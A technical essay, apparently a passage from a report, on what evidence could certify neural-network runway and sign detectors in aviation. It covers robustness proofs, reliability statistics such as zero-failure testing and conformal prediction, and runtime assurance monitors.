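A rough calculation shows how little of the ODD a local proof covers. Suppose each proof allows every pixel to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps, and the white runway stripes are 100 steps brighter than the asphalt. If a stripe's edge moves by a fiftieth of a pixel, the pixel it crosses changes by 2 steps. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, so a pixel near the centre covers about 0.065 degrees. If the camera turns more than about 0.0013 degrees either way, the new image is therefore outside the set the proof covers.

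Bougacha and colleagues allow the aircraft's heading to differ from the runway's by up to 24 degrees either way over most of the approach. For one runway in one kind of light, covering that range at a single position, with everything else fixed, would take about 18,000 proofs. The aircraft's position and orientation involve six numbers, so 10,000 images of that runway in that light, spaced on an even grid, would provide fewer than five values for each. Neighbouring images would be more than a kilometre apart along the approach, or about 10 degrees apart in heading.

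The proofs provide no evidence that the detector is right in the gaps, though it may well be. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would ideally like to know how robust a network is around all relevant inputs, not just one. Verifying inputs in groups saves time, but somebody still has to supply the inputs. The proofs also apply to only one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that provable robustness varies greatly between networks trained identically except for the random seed. A manufacturer that retrains its detector therefore has to repeat the proofs.

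### Choosing a better set of images

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) observes that any proof about "small" changes depends on how one defines "small". Each definition covers a different set of changes and adds an assumption that someone must check outside the proof.

| Input set | What it covers | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Independent change in each pixel | Sensor noise up to a limit | The limit is at least as large as the camera's real noise |
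| Change in brightness or contrast | The same adjustment across the whole image | Light changes evenly, without new shadows or glare |
| Camera movement | Nearby views of a flat surface | The surface is flat, the lens is known and nothing blocks the view |
| Geometric model of an object | Every view of the object within a range of positions | The real image matches the model, apart from limited noise |
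| Learned image generator | Generated images for every vehicle state and chosen condition | The generator can produce whatever the real camera would record |

Enlarging the per-pixel set until it contains the other changes does not work. The limit would have to be 100 steps to include a stripe that has moved by a whole pixel, but a limit of 50 is already enough to darken every stripe and brighten the asphalt until they match. The markings would then be invisible, so the property would be false even for an ideal detector.

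Sets with fewer unknowns avoid this. An image made 20 steps brighter throughout is far outside a 2-step set, but one number describes the change. *VerifIoU* cites work that checked networks against noise and changes in brightness and contrast. Those networks estimate an aircraft's position during landing. Such a proof does not cover a cloud's shadow across half the runway.

### Moving the camera

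A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. If engineers know the camera's focal length, its position relative to the surface and how it moves, they can calculate which point in the original photograph each pixel in the new view shows. The pixel's new value is a weighted average of the original pixels around that point, and it follows a curve as the camera turns.

Durand and colleagues enclose each curve between straight-line segments. They first fit the segments to sampled points, which may leave parts of the curve outside. They then use a limit on how fast the curve can change to move the segments outwards until they are guaranteed to contain it. This lets a verifier check the network for a whole range of angles or distances, with one unknown instead of thousands of independent pixels.

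The method assumes a flat surface, known lens distortion and no objects that block the view. Flatness does not matter if the camera only rotates, because its position stays the same. A runway is close to flat, but the buildings and trees around it are not. The photograph has no data for areas that come into view at its edges, so the method fills those pixels with black or copied image content. The experiments changed one angle or distance at a time, but an aircraft on approach moves in several ways at once.

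For their runway example, Durand and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. At that size, with the field of view in *LARD 2.0*, a 45-metre runway seen from 6,000 metres would be about a fifth of a pixel wide. They also replaced detection with a yes-or-no question, whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. They labelled images with a runway of more than 25 pixels "yes" and those with less than one pixel "no", and left out the rest. On the test images, the network found 161 of 187 runways and wrongly reported a runway in 36 of the 469 images without one.

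The researchers then tried to prove robustness on images that the network had classified correctly. They succeeded for 16% when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1 degree. An airliner at 70 metres a second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds, and 7 metres between images if the camera takes ten a second. The developers had not trained this network for robustness, so one trained for it might do well. The method certified no images from a standard set of traffic sign photographs for rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a metre, although many of those runs reached their time limit.

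Going back from classification to detection would also change the property to be proved. When the camera turns slightly, a classifier's output should still be "a runway is visible", but a detector's box should move with the runway, so a proof that the box stays in the same place would show that the detector is wrong. A turn of 1 degree shifts the runway by about 15 pixels in a *LARD 2.0* image, twice the runway's width at 6,000 metres.

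### Generating the images from geometry

If a model generates every image from a known camera position, the correct answer for each image is also known. Engineers can then state an accuracy requirement for a whole region of camera positions instead of for changes around one photograph. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. Its generator has no learned parts. It calculates where the corners of each shape appear in the image and fills in the pixels between them in pure black and white.

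They train a second network to work back from the image to the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation. After measuring its error on a grid of poses, they extend the result to the poses in between with the bound

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + e.

Here e is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate can change with the image.

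For a scale model of runway markings, 30 by 10 centimetres in size and 1.2 to 4 metres from the camera, the error bounds are 2.03 metres and 31 degrees. These are too large to be useful, because a device that ignored the image and always reported the middle of the permitted region would be wrong by at most about 1.64 metres and 20 degrees. The bounds for a road sign, 43 centimetres and 22 degrees, are better than such a guess.

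The proof also has a gap. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1, but no finite value is correct for a black-and-white image, because a pixel flips all at once however slowly the camera moves. If L₁ were finite, a small enough movement could never flip a pixel, and a series of such movements could take the camera anywhere without changing the image. Repairing the proof would require a limit on how many pixels can flip between neighbouring points on the grid. The researchers also set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, although they acknowledge that poses very close together must do so.

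Even a repaired bound would apply only if the object is completely in view, the number of wrong pixels stays within a fixed limit, and other objects barely intrude. A large obstruction or an overall change in the light can exceed the pixel limit. An operator would have to detect such conditions during the landing or rule them out in the ODD.

### Generating the images with another network

Proofs about vehicle safety need a model that produces an image for each state the vehicle may reach, so that the verifier can follow the loop from image to control action to next state. When simple geometry can't describe the scene, researchers train a network to generate the images. Earlier work often used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn the vehicle's state and some random numbers into an image. The random numbers have no direct physical meaning, so the range of them that a proof covers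 does not correspond to any clear range of weather or light.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the random numbers with a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. On held-out images, their generator was more accurate than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. They tested their verification procedure on a simulated car that has to brake in an emergency. With an existing GAN, the procedure resolved every starting state, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. With their own generator, it resolved over 80% of the states in a colour version of the task. Resolved states include both those proved safe and those from which the procedure found an unsafe outcome.

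A proof of this kind covers everything the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but even a sound over-approximation of that output may omit images the camera could record. DO-333 would require the generator to be a conservative representation of the camera, meaning that it can produce every image the camera could record. Similarity to held-out images, which here come from a simulator, cannot establish that. Akinwande and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful.

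### Structural coverage

Some researchers have looked for the missing evidence in the network's structure by adapting the coverage measures that DO-178C applies to conventional tests. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. The main criticism, reported in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), is that tests can easily reach high coverage without showing that the network is resilient.

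Stricter versions are modeled on the level A rule that each condition must change a decision on its own. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes them as requiring tests in which each neuron independently affects each neuron in the next layer. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that full coverage in the conventional sense is either trivial or intractable. A network built from smooth functions such as tanh has no branches, so one test covers it. In a ReLU network, every unit is a branch, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

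A deeper problem is that neurons have no assigned meaning. The altitude warning has a branch for "below 500 feet" because a requirement distinguishes that case. But if no test image activates neuron 212, engineers can't look up a requirement that explains what it is for. In the earlier two-unit network, the inputs 0 and 1 give full coverage because they switch each unit both on and off, but this doesn't show whether the distance from 0.5 was the right thing to calculate.

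*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* predicts that certification procedures will adopt these metrics because they resemble the ones already established for conventional software. The resemblance is weak support, because the link to requirements is what makes coverage informative in conventional software. Developers can still use low coverage as a hint about which images to add.

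### Looking for meaning inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network's internal numbers represent. Complete success would let engineers review a network much as they review code. Valentin and colleagues have a more limited aim, which is to show that a network that locates the four corners of a runway relies on the runway itself and not on the appearance of a particular image source.

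The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers express each description as a combination of at most 8 features from a dictionary of 512. They then measure how often each feature occurs in images from two simulators and two satellite services. They label the half of the features whose rates vary least across these four sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". The names fit the examples they show, in which contentful features respond to threshold markings and runway edges, and stylistic ones to rendering artefacts.

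About 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation falls on contentful features. This is some evidence that the network does not rely on a crude shortcut, such as recognising the simulator. But a second network without pretraining scored 80%, statistically the same, even though its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. An authority therefore cannot use the score to determine which of the two networks is more accurate.

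The labels depend on the four sources differing enough. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four had clear skies, features that respond to clear skies would count as contentful. The concern is realistic because *LARD 2.0* restricts its ODD to ideal weather. Valentin and colleagues have also not yet tested the effect of removing individual features, so the score describes what the final calculation weights but can't identify the cause of a particular error.

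The features also provide a runtime check. A simple classifier using 34 of the 512 features distinguishes images that contain the runway from crops that leave out all its corners. Given one image of each kind, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time. These crops are an easier test than a runway half hidden by fog. None of these results bounds the error on unexamined images, so they can support a review of the network but cannot replace a proof or a test.

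### The credit a local proof can earn

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends proofs about per-pixel changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. That argument is most convincing when an attacker can alter the pixels. In a landing without an attacker, a counterexample may be a noise pattern that no camera would produce, so failing the test does not show that the detector is unsafe. Passing is still useful because it rules out some noise as a cause of error.

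A developer would naturally use such a proof in place of noise tests. A sound proof covers every noise pattern within the limit, whereas a thousand tests with random noise can still miss a harmful one. Cofer (2023) reports that Collins Aerospace, in its ForMuLA project with EASA, proposed formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of certification objectives. He compares checking a network's response near the edge of its ODD with the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C.

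An authority could reasonably let a local proof replace noise tests around the same image if the developer shows that:

- the output for the original image is correct
- the permitted change is at least as large as the noise measured on the installed camera
- the proof applies to the final weights and to the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer

The proof should not reduce the number of different images the developer has to test, or count towards coverage of the ODD or an hourly failure rate. Proofs about camera movement could replace some tests from nearby viewpoints on the same terms, if the developer also justifies the geometric assumptions. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns of the risks when users expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness. On a detector's certificate, "no change of up to 2 brightness steps alters the output on 9,400 of these 10,000 images" is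 harder to misread than "provably robust".

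## Statistical performance targets and how much testing they need

Developers can estimate how often a detector will be wrong in service by testing it on a random sample of the situations it will meet. A proof about images close to a test photograph does not provide this estimate. An authority could accept the component if the tests show, with confidence 1 − α, that its failure probability is below a limit p for a stated population of situations.

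The population might be all landings by one airline's fleet in a year. A detector that fails in one of 10,000 such landings could still fail in one of every 100 landings in fog, so a failure probability means little without a stated population. A test at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) gives a component whose failure probability is p or higher at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a component that passed is good enough can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the component was to be good enough before the test.

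### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component passes n independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The developer needs that chance to be no more than α, which gives

n = ln(1/α) / p.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/p failure-free trials. The same formula works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. The table applies it to the aviation targets, using the earlier example of a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year.

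| Target per hour | Severity | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Even if the fleet operated for its full 30-year life without a failure, the data would support a failure-rate limit of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and airlines would already be retiring the aircraft by then.

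One failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/p to 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p. Developers would normally correct the fault, but then the earlier hours belong to a different version. With conventional software, they can argue that a small correction did not affect the rest of the program. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so there is little reason to count the old hours. A simulator can accumulate test hours much faster, but the result then applies only to simulated images.

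### The case against testing for 10⁻⁹

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software at these levels. They also considered workarounds. One is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but this means extrapolating to failure rates far below any that the tests can observe. Another is to run several separately written versions and multiply their failure rates, but this requires evidence that the versions fail independently, which is equally hard to obtain.

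Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an assessor should believe after a successful test. Suppose the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that density, which is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

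After a thousand-hour test, an assessor can expect a billion failure-free hours only if they were nearly that confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this prior confidence, including good development practice and experience with similar systems, and found none strong enough. They concluded that nobody could demonstrate this level of reliability, not that the systems were dangerous.

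### Starting with some confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, partly addresses this problem. Assessors usually have some reason to trust a program before testing it, but they cannot credibly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. With this method, they state only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

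For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault. The other 10% of the belief could be at any failure rate λ. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst case is in between. After t failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is

0.1·λ·e^(−λt) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−λt)),

which can never exceed about 0.04/t, a value it reaches when λ is close to 1/t. An expected rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes 39 million failure-free hours, compared with a billion for the assessor who starts with no view. The chance of another t hours without a failure is at least 97%, instead of 50%.

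The method helps less if the authority wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹. With the same starting belief, that still takes about 750 million hours.

The method is also harder to apply to learned perception. A developer who has watched a detector miss runways in test images cannot be 90% sure that it has no faults. Later versions of the method replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below some small value", but the assessor still has to justify the 90%. For conventional flight software, the assessor can cite requirements traced to code and decades of service, which learned detectors lack. The argument is more plausible for a complete vehicle function in which other equipment catches the detector's errors.

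### Generalisation bounds

Developers of networks count errors on images, not failures per hour. A generalisation bound is a limit, holding with stated probability, on how far a model's error in use can differ from its error on the data examined. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) asks applicants to provide such bounds and gives a formula that goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971:

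gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension of the family of models from which training selects one. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs, suitably chosen, that the family can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for the family of rules that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, because they can give one number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". A family that can label a million images in any way could also memorise a million wrong labels, so a low error on those images would not be evidence of a low error on new ones.

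With d = 10⁶, n = 10⁷ and δ = 0.05, the permitted gap is about 0.55. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training images could be wrong on 56% of new ones, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. The bound is this loose because it covers every model in the family and every possible distribution of images.

A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the model first and then testing it on new images. The size of the network no longer matters, because there is only one model to consider. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with confidence 1 − α,

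true error ≤ measured error + √[ln(1/α) / (2n)].

For 100,000 independent test images and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 0.004. EASA accepts this route but notes that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

The calculation is valid only if the developer did not use the test images to choose the model. If a team tests 20 models on the same images and keeps the best, it has to divide α by 20, which raises the margin to 0.0055. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) warns that uncontrolled testing of several models can invalidate the guarantee.

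Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound at low error rates, because it allows for as much random variation as there would be at an error rate of one half. If the detector made no mistakes on the 100,000 images, the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on its error rate, about 130 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin.

### What CoDANN and MLEAP found

EASA has supported several studies of whether these bounds are practical. The first, CoDANN, was a joint project with Daedalean, a Zurich developer of autonomous flight software. The project's 2020 report examined a landing guidance system. EASA's guidance cites it as finding that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

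The second project, which ran until May 2021, examined a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues hold that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if inputs in service follow the distribution identified during development. A developer therefore needs a way to detect inputs that do not follow it.

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) covers a two-year study by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. They calculated generalisation bounds for networks that transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, find damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproduce the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some complexity measures that researchers use in such bounds even had better values for networks that generalised worse.

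The MLEAP researchers also question what a figure such as 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. One detector might miss the runway in one image out of 20 on every approach, which later processing could probably correct. Another might miss the runway in every image at one airport out of 20. Both are 95% accurate if every airport contributes the same number of images. The researchers recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction.

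### From errors per image to hazards per hour

To compare an error rate per image with an hourly target, engineers have to define how many errors, and in what pattern, create a hazard. The runway detector processes about 800 images per landing. Suppose its target is one failed approach in 10,000 and its errors are independent. If a single wrong box causes a failed approach, the permitted error rate per image is 10⁻⁴/800, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If failure takes ten wrong boxes in a row (one second of images), the permitted rate is about 0.2. For the same target, these two definitions give per-image requirements that differ by a factor of more than a million.

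Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a complete example, a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The steps are as follows:

1. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a hazard, gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
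2. An average flight passes two signs, so the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.
3. The detector processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if 7 or more are misses.
4. If each image has an independent miss probability q, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, i)·qⁱ·(1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.
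5. This sum equals the budget at q = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A detector that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000. Pai calculates from Hoeffding's inequality that the developer needs 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate to within 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1.

### Why consecutive images are not independent

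The fourth step assumes that missing a sign in one image doesn't make the detector more likely to miss it in the next. But consecutive images show the same sign in the same light, and a frozen network treats similar images similarly. Suppose glare or dirt makes 1% of signs undetectable in all of their images, and the detector misses the other signs in about 9% of images. The average miss rate is still 10%, as required, but the system fails on at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

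Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set requirements, and says that developers must verify those requirements on realistic sequences, for which the formula does not hold. This approach is reasonable, but it means that testing the per-image rate is not enough. Developers also have to test the per-sign budget directly, which takes about 15,000 separate encounters with signs under the zero-failure rule.

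Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information in such groups. If each group contains m images whose errors have correlation r, then N images provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)·r) independent ones. With 800 images per landing and a correlation of 0.1, 80,000 images from 100 landings provide about as much information as 990 independent images.

A large test set can provide little evidence if its images come from only a few flights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft, with a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. The test set has 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If the detector made no errors and the images were independent, the upper limit on its error rate per image would be about 9 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. If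 each flight counts as one approach, nine successes would show only that fewer than about 28% of approaches fail, at the same confidence level.

They estimate the failure probability from simulation rather than from those images. An algorithm chooses positions in a simulator, runs the detector there, and fits a model that predicts where the detector will fail. Weighting these predictions by how often aircraft are expected to be in each position gives a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, well above the target. The researchers stopped the algorithm after only 33 rounds to illustrate what an applicant could do next, such as activating the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it works better.

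This is a sensible use of the ODD, but an authority should ask for new test data from the smaller region, because the developer chose that region after seeing where the failures were. Each simulated sample also represents a single position, so the estimate is closer to a failure rate per image than to a rate per approach.

*LARD 2.0* has about 110,000 images, but they show only about 980 runways at 260 airports, and five image sources depict many of the same scenes. Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half the airports for testing, so the detector is not tested on runways it saw in training. The test airports are not a random sample, because the researchers began with the 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor imagery. Even if they were, and the detector worked at all 130 or so, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of airports where it fails would be about 2.3%. The researchers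 also drew aircraft positions uniformly from the permitted ranges, whereas airliners mostly fly close to the centre of the approach path. An error rate measured on these images therefore applies to a different population of approaches from the one flown in service.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses data to set a margin of error for each output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two versions of the YOLO detector, with a risk level that the user sets, and introduces a measure of detection performance that accounts for the conformal guarantee.

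In a simple version with a 5% risk, the developer collects 999 images not used in training, with the true runway box marked in each. For each image, the developer measures how many pixels the detector's box must grow on every side to contain the true box. The margin is the 950th smallest of these numbers. If that is 6 pixels, the system enlarges every box by 6 pixels on each side in service.

If the new image and the 999 earlier ones come from the same population in random order, the new image's required margin is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It is therefore among the 950 smallest with probability 95%, in which case the enlarged box contains the runway. This holds for any network, regardless of size.

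Enlarging the box also makes its errors more likely to be on the safe side. The next stage of the landing system searches for the runway's corners inside the box, so a box that is too large is better than one that cuts off a corner. The enlarged box resembles an over-approximation, except that it contains the whole runway with 95% probability instead of always.

The 95% is an average over all images. If the enlarged box contains the runway in 99% of close-range images but only 59% of distant ones, and one image in ten is distant, the average is still 95%. Developers can calibrate separately for each distance, but they then need a separate set of images for each. The guarantee also doesn't cover a whole approach, because errors in successive images can occur together. If the detector draws no box, there is nothing to enlarge, so developers have to count such misses separately.

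The guarantee does not hold when operating conditions differ from those used for calibration. Suppose the developer calibrates the enlarged box to contain the runway 95% of the time in clear weather, but 20% of landings take place in haze, where it does so only 70% of the time. The overall rate falls to 90%, so the box fails to contain the runway twice as often as intended, and the method gives the crew no warning of this.

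Conformal prediction also needs large samples. For a risk of α, it needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, because no finite margin is large enough with fewer. That is 9,999 images for a risk of 10⁻⁴ and about a billion for 10⁻⁹.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose turning statistical testing into a formal certificate. An authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is below the acceptable probability.

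RoMA creates many randomly disturbed copies of one image and records the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong label on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

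Separating the two decisions is useful because the authority has to state publicly what risk it accepts, and anyone can repeat the test and refute the certificate. But the proposed target, 10⁻⁹ per operational hour at 99% confidence, is impractical to verify with this method. Hoeffding's margin falls below 10⁻⁹ only with about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give this figure. They acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are very conservative and could reject systems that are safe enough.

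Assuming a normal distribution is also a problem, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no data. A statistical test can confirm that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but it can't show whether values that far out follow the same pattern. In one comparison on language models, RoMA's estimate was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That is impressive for an estimate of ordinary robustness, but the difference is 1.7 million times the proposed target of 10⁻⁹.

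gRoMA also examines only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. A braking system that failed to recognise 5% of pedestrians could therefore still receive a perfect score. And the result is a probability per disturbed image, which someone would have to convert to an hourly rate in the way described above.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system for cars but report no measured failure rate for it. They leave a full test on a real system to future work and warn that random sampling may miss a narrow set of disturbances that causes a catastrophic error.

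### Whether the error rate belongs in a safety assessment

Conventional safety assessments assign failure rates to hardware but not to software. For learned components, however, EASA says that where an assessment needs numbers, developers should use their performance measurements to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure occurs. EASA suggests starting from the error on the training data, adding the generalisation gap, and then working out how later processing changes the result. Because this estimate is only an average, applicants should also look for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually frequent. EASA concedes that relating such probabilities to safety analysis is still difficult.

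Pai defends the change by defining a frozen network's failure probability as the total probability of all the images it gets wrong. He includes this probability in the fault tree for the taxiing system but leaves out errors in the conventional software, as standard practice requires. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) also estimate error statistically in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, using a freight train's obstacle detector as their example.

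A faulty conventional program also has a failure rate in the same sense, but in practice its developers correct every fault they find, and the remaining ones usually cause failures too rarely to measure. Developers knowingly release a detector with errors that are frequent enough to count. Leaving those errors out of the fault tree would mean assigning them a rate of zero, which everyone knows is false.

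A more serious objection is that the failure rate depends on where and when the vehicle operates. Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. An airline that makes 0.1% of its approaches in fog would have a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, but an airline that makes 5% of them in fog would have a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, 25 times as high. The detector's errors are "statistically controllable", as the FAA requires for its numerical targets, only while the mix of conditions stays close to the one the developer tested.

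An authority could accept a measured failure rate if the applicant uses the upper confidence limit instead of the average, counts whole approaches or encounters instead of images, and checks in service that the conditions have not changed. A target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach would then require about 30,000 approaches without a failure. If 1,000 airliners carried the detector without connecting it to the autopilot and each landed four times a day, they would complete those approaches in about eight days. The developer would still have to spread the recordings over a year to include every season, and compare the detector's output with an independent record of the aircraft's position.

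## Monitors, redundancy and operating limits

An authority could approve a detector that fails more often than the target allows, provided that the rest of the vehicle keeps its errors from causing harm. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), Collins Aerospace accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep them from affecting safety. The basic relation is

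hazard rate = component error rate × probability that an error goes uncaught.

If a detector makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and the rest of the system misses one in every 10,000 of those errors, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Developers need evidence for both the detector's error rate and the fraction of errors the monitor misses. Under the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch about 30,000 errors without a miss to show that it misses at most one in 10,000. At one error per 1,000 hours, that many errors would take 30 million hours to occur naturally, which is as long as testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Developers therefore have to create errors artificially, and the result is valid only to the extent that those errors resemble the ones the detector makes in service.

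### Runtime assurance

The usual design, called runtime assurance, surrounds the learned component with simple, conventionally developed parts that can take over from it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable but less trusted one.

The standards body ASTM International published a standard for this design in 2017 and revised it as F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is for uncrewed aircraft, though ASTM expects that it may also suit parts of crewed ones. The standard uses the term "complex function" for anything that developers have not built to accepted aerospace practice, including neural networks. Four other parts surround the complex function:

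| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are in range and consistent with each other |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and decides which output to use |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time |
| Recovery function | Provides an output that keeps the aircraft in a safe state |

Designers must develop these four parts to the level that the safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that this is the level the complex function would have needed. If a wrong runway position could be catastrophic, the monitor and the fallback must both meet level A, although the fallback may perform less well than the network. EASA, however, does not let an applicant lower the assurance level of the learned part because of these safeguards.

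ASTM also requires two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one triggers the recovery function, and designers must place it far enough inside the outer limit to allow for every delay, from sensor input to completed recovery. Suppose an aircraft drifts sideways at 2 metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to detect the drift, and recovery takes another 3 seconds. The inner limit must then be at least 7 metres inside the outer one.

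The most important requirement for perception is that designers use the system only in situations where the monitor can recognise misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. To meet it, designers work out which situations the monitor and the recovery functions each cover. Where there is a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues let designers either develop another monitor or recovery function or prohibit operation.

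ASTM recommends that designers keep unnecessary activations to an acceptable rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use runtime assurance to excuse a badly designed complex function. It lists easier upgrades among the benefits, because a developer can replace the complex function with fewer changes to the approval. This calls for some caution with a retrained detector, because the new network may make different errors and the monitor's record of catching the old ones may not carry over.

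### Stopping a train and abandoning a landing

A freight train whose obstacle detector becomes unreliable can brake to a stop. The stopped train is normally safe because the signalling keeps other trains away, though it may block the line. However, stopping from 120 km/h at an assumed deceleration of 0.5 m/s² takes about 1.1 kilometres, so a monitor that detects a missed obstacle at 500 metres can reduce the speed of the collision but not prevent it.

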